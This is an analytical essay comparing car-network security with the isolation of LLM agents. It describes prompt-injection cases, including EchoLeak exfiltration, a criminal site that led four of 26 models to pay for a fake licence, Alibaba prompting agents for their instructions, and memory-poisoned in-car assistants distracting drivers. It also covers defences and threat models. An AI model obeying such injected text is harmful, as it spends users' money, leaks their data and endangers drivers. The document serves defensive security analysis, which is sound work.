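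*Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*, a BBC article by McManus (2026), quotes Gianfranco Vinucci of the Hungarian security company PCA Cyber Security, who considers it practically impossible for carmakers to verify every line of every supplier's code. The problem now extends beyond the car to external apps, websites and cloud services, which are the source of more than a third of software vulnerabilities in connected cars, according to McRae (2026), in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*. That figure is consistent with the lesson but doesn't establish it, since a cloud service can have a flaw that has nothing to do with how it connects to the car.

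There are also clear exceptions, where the problem arose within a single component. The memory error in the Leaf's interface chip was in one routine of Bosch's firmware, and the Model 3's gateway failed because of the order of steps in its own update process. Prompt injection also happens inside a single model.

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort attacks on agents by five boundaries, such as those between the agent and its tools or between one agent and another. They argue that prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning often share a cause, the loss of isolation at a boundary. Their survey can't show that flaws gather at boundaries, though, because they assign every failure to the boundary where isolation first broke. Only the 2011 study comes close to counting where flaws occur, and it covers one model of car.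 The lesson is therefore useful mainly as a guide to where to look first.

### Checks by the receiver

The Jeep's brake unit could still refuse a false braking command after the researchers took over the head unit and the interface chip, but the Leaf's driver-assistance controller accepted a steering command while the car was moving. Claude's browser extension started tasks without checking that the user had clicked.

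In agents, a check on each tool call serves the same purpose as the receiver's check in a vehicle network. Progent's rules stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks that worked on an undefended agent. In ZoneClaw's tests of the split OpenClaw agent, the main obstacle to attacks was the acting agent's own judgement, and half of the memory attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 still worked.

A receiver's check works only if the attacker can't control the information it uses. The Tesla's boot would not open at speed until researchers stopped the gateway from forwarding the messages the check relied on. Chrome's critic and Claude Code's classifier receive no page content for the same reason. Sometimes the receiver also has nothing to check a request against. A brake unit can compare a command with the car's speed, but an email program has no similar measurement for detecting that a plausible message to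 the caretaker is false.

This lesson and the rule about rewriting the barrier have the broadest support of the four, because both apply to cars and agents and the cases suggest why they work.

### Does isolation decay under feature pressure?

The claim that isolation decays under feature pressure does not fit many of these cases, because their boundaries were never sound. Demand for features explains some of the designs, but it did not weaken a boundary that had once worked. The first test car's networks were separate largely because of bandwidth. The Jeep's head unit was on both buses from the beginning, Copilot always put strangers' emails beside internal documents, and OpenClaw's sandbox is off unless the owner turns it on. There is no sign that the Leaf's gateway ever had stricter rules.

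Other boundaries did loosen after release, mostly in agents. OpenAI let users give Codex internet access soon after launch, many Claude Code users wrote standing rules for shell commands, and Claude in Chrome now asks before opening financial sites it used to block. In cars, the clearest example is owners fitting bypass modules. A court also made Stellantis drop its conditions for repairers in Europe, but that change came from a legal duty rather than demand for a new feature.

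Vendors in both fields strengthened several boundaries. Tesla added code signing, blocked downgrades to older software and, in the Model 3, made the bootloader check signatures. Fiat Chrysler put gateways into later models. GitHub and OpenAI introduced lockdown modes, and Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox. Many of these changes followed a published attack, although Tesla had been working on code signing before Keen's report.

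Loosening a boundary doesn't always make a product less secure. Auto mode in Claude Code removed most approval prompts, but in Anthropic's study it caught far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Counting the paths a company opens therefore doesn't measure how secure its product is.

The argument for decay has five steps, and the evidence for them differs.

1. *The product takes in untrusted input and can perform privileged actions.* All nine cases fit, but only because a product without both wouldn't belong among them.
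2. *Some valuable features need information or requests to cross the boundary.* This has the best support. Parking assistance has to send steering commands. A strict two-model agent that received nothing from bug reports fixed no bugs.
3. *The check on the path tests something simpler than whether the request is legitimate.* The Leaf's gateway checked a number, the browser in EchoLeak checked the first destination, and Claude Code's standing rules check how a command begins. FIDES does better because it checks where data came from, but that doesn't show whether the data is true.
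4. *People notice a missing feature at once and a weak check only after an attack.* Bypass modules and skipped prompts are consistent with this. So is the Jeep, where a penetration test found a potential vulnerability 18 months before the patch. None of these cases includes a measurement of why people chose as they did.
5. *The paths therefore widen over time.* The coding agents and Claude in Chrome support this step. Tesla's gateway contradicts it, at least as a general law.

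Many of the paths that engineers allow across the boundary in a product's first design are there because features need them, and demand for new features creates pressure to add more later. Whether the boundary then weakens depends on what counters that pressure, which in these cases was usually a public demonstration, a regulator or a company's own security team.

### Fixed messages and natural language

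The most serious objection to the comparison is that an allowlist, one of the best tools for a vehicle gateway, has no direct equivalent for free text. CAN messages are short and have a fixed format, so an engineer can, in principle, list every message the radio needs to send and block the rest, but nobody can list every legitimate sentence in an email.

Designers can reduce untrusted text to fixed fields, as Jacob and colleagues did, although their bug-fixing agent then completed fewer tasks. The comparison with cars applies fairly well to such an agent but poorly to one whose planner reads whole web pages.

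Format can help a model resist injections even when no software enforces it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed web pages containing real injections. Compliance with the injections reached 8% when the models received plain text, with the highest rates among smaller models, but was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the pages kept their structure. A gateway's software rejects any message that breaks the rules, whereas a page's structure only gives the model a better chance of recognising what it is reading.

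The difference sometimes favours agents. A control unit without a further check acts on every valid but false command, while a well-trained model ignores most injections. Training can improve that rate, and cars have no similar defence.

### Easy targets and failure rates

Valasek and Miller chose the Jeep because it looked like one of the easier cars to attack. Researchers are also less likely to give a conference talk about a car they failed to hack. PCA Cyber Security tests some vehicles for carmakers or worried owners and others for its own research, according to McManus. Carmakers have little reason to publish the tests they pay for. We therefore can't estimate from published attacks what share of cars would resist one without also knowing how many cars researchers tried and failed to hack.

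The agent studies also have selection problems. Cheng and Tsao kept only the 649 attacks that had beaten a single agent. Nasr and colleagues reported results for all 12 defences they attacked, which is better, but they chose those defences from published research rather than at random from products in use.

Selected cases can still show how a barrier fails. Tests on one Jeep showed that an interface chip gives limited protection if the head unit can replace the chip's firmware, although a single car can't show how many others had the same fault in 2015.

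### Higher costs and faster patches

A barrier may be worth building even if attackers eventually get past it. About five months passed between the researchers' report on the Jeep's head unit and their report on the interface chip. Miller thought code signing would probably have made him and Valasek give up. For the Leaf, the PCAutomotive team needed a way in over Bluetooth, a memory error in the chip and a gap in the gateway's rules. According to Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026), an attacker would probably have to defeat several layers to reach the driving functions of a current car.

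This matters more against criminals than against researchers, because criminals can choose another target if one is too hard to attack. It matters less for attacks by email, which are easy to repeat.

Online services also have an advantage after an attack. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, while Fiat Chrysler had to get new software into each recalled car. But wireless updates, which Tesla was already using in 2016, have narrowed this gap. Carscoops notes that carmakers can now send fixes to millions of cars overnight. Writing the fix is often the slow part. Microsoft took eight months to patch CoSnitch, even though its customers had nothing to install.

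Speed also helps mainly with specific faults, and researchers were still finding new routes out of Copilot in 2026.

### Criminal use

Criminals already use prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns on real websites. One site posed as software documentation and tried to make coding agents pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a worthless licence key. The other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and four made the payment. Two models wrongly accepted the second site as genuine, but none did when they had the real site for comparison.

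A market for prompt injection tools may also be forming. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint has seen them for sale by subscription on closed criminal forums. Zscaler and Proofpoint both sell protection against attacks, and neither report gives a number of victims.

Most injections on the public web are not criminal. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Website operators had placed 80.6% of these injections on their own sites. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify AI bots, and about 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation.

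Google ran a similar scan and counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It found few attempts to steal data and little sophistication. Both scans started from known phrases, so they would miss an injection that reads like an ordinary office note, the kind that got past Microsoft's classifier. They also didn't cover private email, where EchoLeak would have arrived.

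Legitimate companies can also send injected prompts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud's anti-abuse measures sent agents prompts asking for local data and for their operating instructions. The company says it will stop.

By contrast, there is no record of criminals attacking driving functions remotely, Tamás Pentz of PCA Cyber Security told McManus. His company's researchers have reached a car's steering through its infotainment system. He thinks criminals either lack the technology or expect too little in return. An owner might mistake an attack for a mechanical fault, so the absence of records isn't proof, but after more than ten years of public demonstrations it is fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare.

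Criminals do attack cars in other ways. In 2023 thieves stole a security researcher's car by reaching its electronics through the wiring behind a headlight. In January 2026 attackers broke into the computer systems of Delta, a Russian maker of car alarms, and some owners then couldn't unlock or start their cars with its app. That attack disabled cars remotely, but it went through the company's servers and didn't affect the steering or brakes of a moving vehicle.

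Even a demonstration can be hard to interpret. *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars* (Paganini, 2026) describes remote control of a pickup's lights and audio and surveillance of its cabin. BYD, the manufacturer, replied that the hacker had tapped into the wiring (Carscoops, *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring*, 2026).

Money probably explains the difference in criminal use. Braking a stranger's car earns an attacker nothing unless it can be turned into extortion, whereas an agent may be able to make a payment or reveal a password. The rarity of criminal attacks on cars is therefore a poor reason to be confident that agents are safe.

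### Language-model assistants in cars

Carmakers are now putting language models in the same part of the car as the head unit. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026), from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, gives three examples: BMW's assistant uses Amazon's Alexa model, Volkswagen's uses ChatGPT and Mercedes-Benz's uses Google's Gemini. These assistants can already operate the climate control, windows and lighting, use navigation and booking services, and learn the driver's preferences. The paper doesn't list braking or steering among their functions.

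The untrusted text in their threat model includes emails, WhatsApp messages, calendar entries and the assistant's own long-term memory, which an attacker may have influenced earlier. They don't say which products read which of these. They are most concerned about messages from other companies' agents, such as one that takes restaurant bookings. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, designed for such exchanges, verifies who sent a message, which basic CAN can't do, but it leaves the receiving agent to judge the content. If someone took over a restaurant's genuine agent, it could still pass on an injection, and the assistant might treat that text like the driver's own words.

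The threat model, AgentHeLLM, is based on a rule from automotive security engineering that what needs protection should be identified separately from how an attacker could reach it. Stappen and colleagues object that lists of AI threats mix the two. For instance, "memory poisoning" names a method, which an attacker could use to reveal the driver's location or to frighten the driver with a false warning. They start instead from seven things a victim could lose, including bodily health, privacy, money and the trust of other people.

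For the attacks themselves, they draw the system as a network of actors, such as the driver and the assistant, and data stores, such as a mailbox. A poison path carries the attacker's text towards its target. A trigger path makes someone read that text or open a channel for it. In EchoLeak, the poison was the email, and the trigger was any ordinary question that led Copilot to retrieve it. A program searches the network for the attack with the lowest total cost, where

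cost of a step = cost of passing on the text + cost of opening the channel + cost of getting the text read

The second term is zero if a conversation is already open. The third is low if the assistant checks a mailbox automatically, and higher if the attacker must first get someone to ask about the mailbox. An engineer can therefore use the model to find out how much an automatic feature shortens the route to the driver.

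AgentHeLLM also covers harm that needs no forbidden action. Without exceeding its permissions, a manipulated assistant could keep asking the driver questions on a motorway or run the heating until an electric car's battery is low. Research cited by Stappen and colleagues found that voice interactions can impair a driver's attention for up to 27 seconds after they end. This also makes the driver a poor person to ask for approval.

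The model has considerable limits. It shows that a path exists but not how likely an attack is to succeed, because it treats every connection as equally easy to exploit. It also assumes a fixed set of agents, and Stappen and colleagues haven't validated it on a production car.

AgentHeLLM only finds routes. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) proposes an architecture that would block some of them. A personal agent talks to the driver and outside services, and passes only a general goal to a driving strategy agent, which proposes manoeuvres. Ordinary software with fixed rules checks each proposal against the shape of the road, the risk of collision and limits on acceleration before it reaches the controls. This is the kind of receiver's check that worked in the Jeep's brake unit, and it suits driving because software can measure speed and distance.

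The assistant may not stay limited to the car's comfort functions. Pentz points out that the infotainment system can't be completely separate, because functions such as parking assistance need both the screen and control of the car. If drivers can one day ask the assistant to park or to drive them somewhere, those requests will create another permitted path to the car's controls. Fixed rules could block a manoeuvre that would cause a collision, but they would allow a safe drive to an address that a stranger had put in the calendar.
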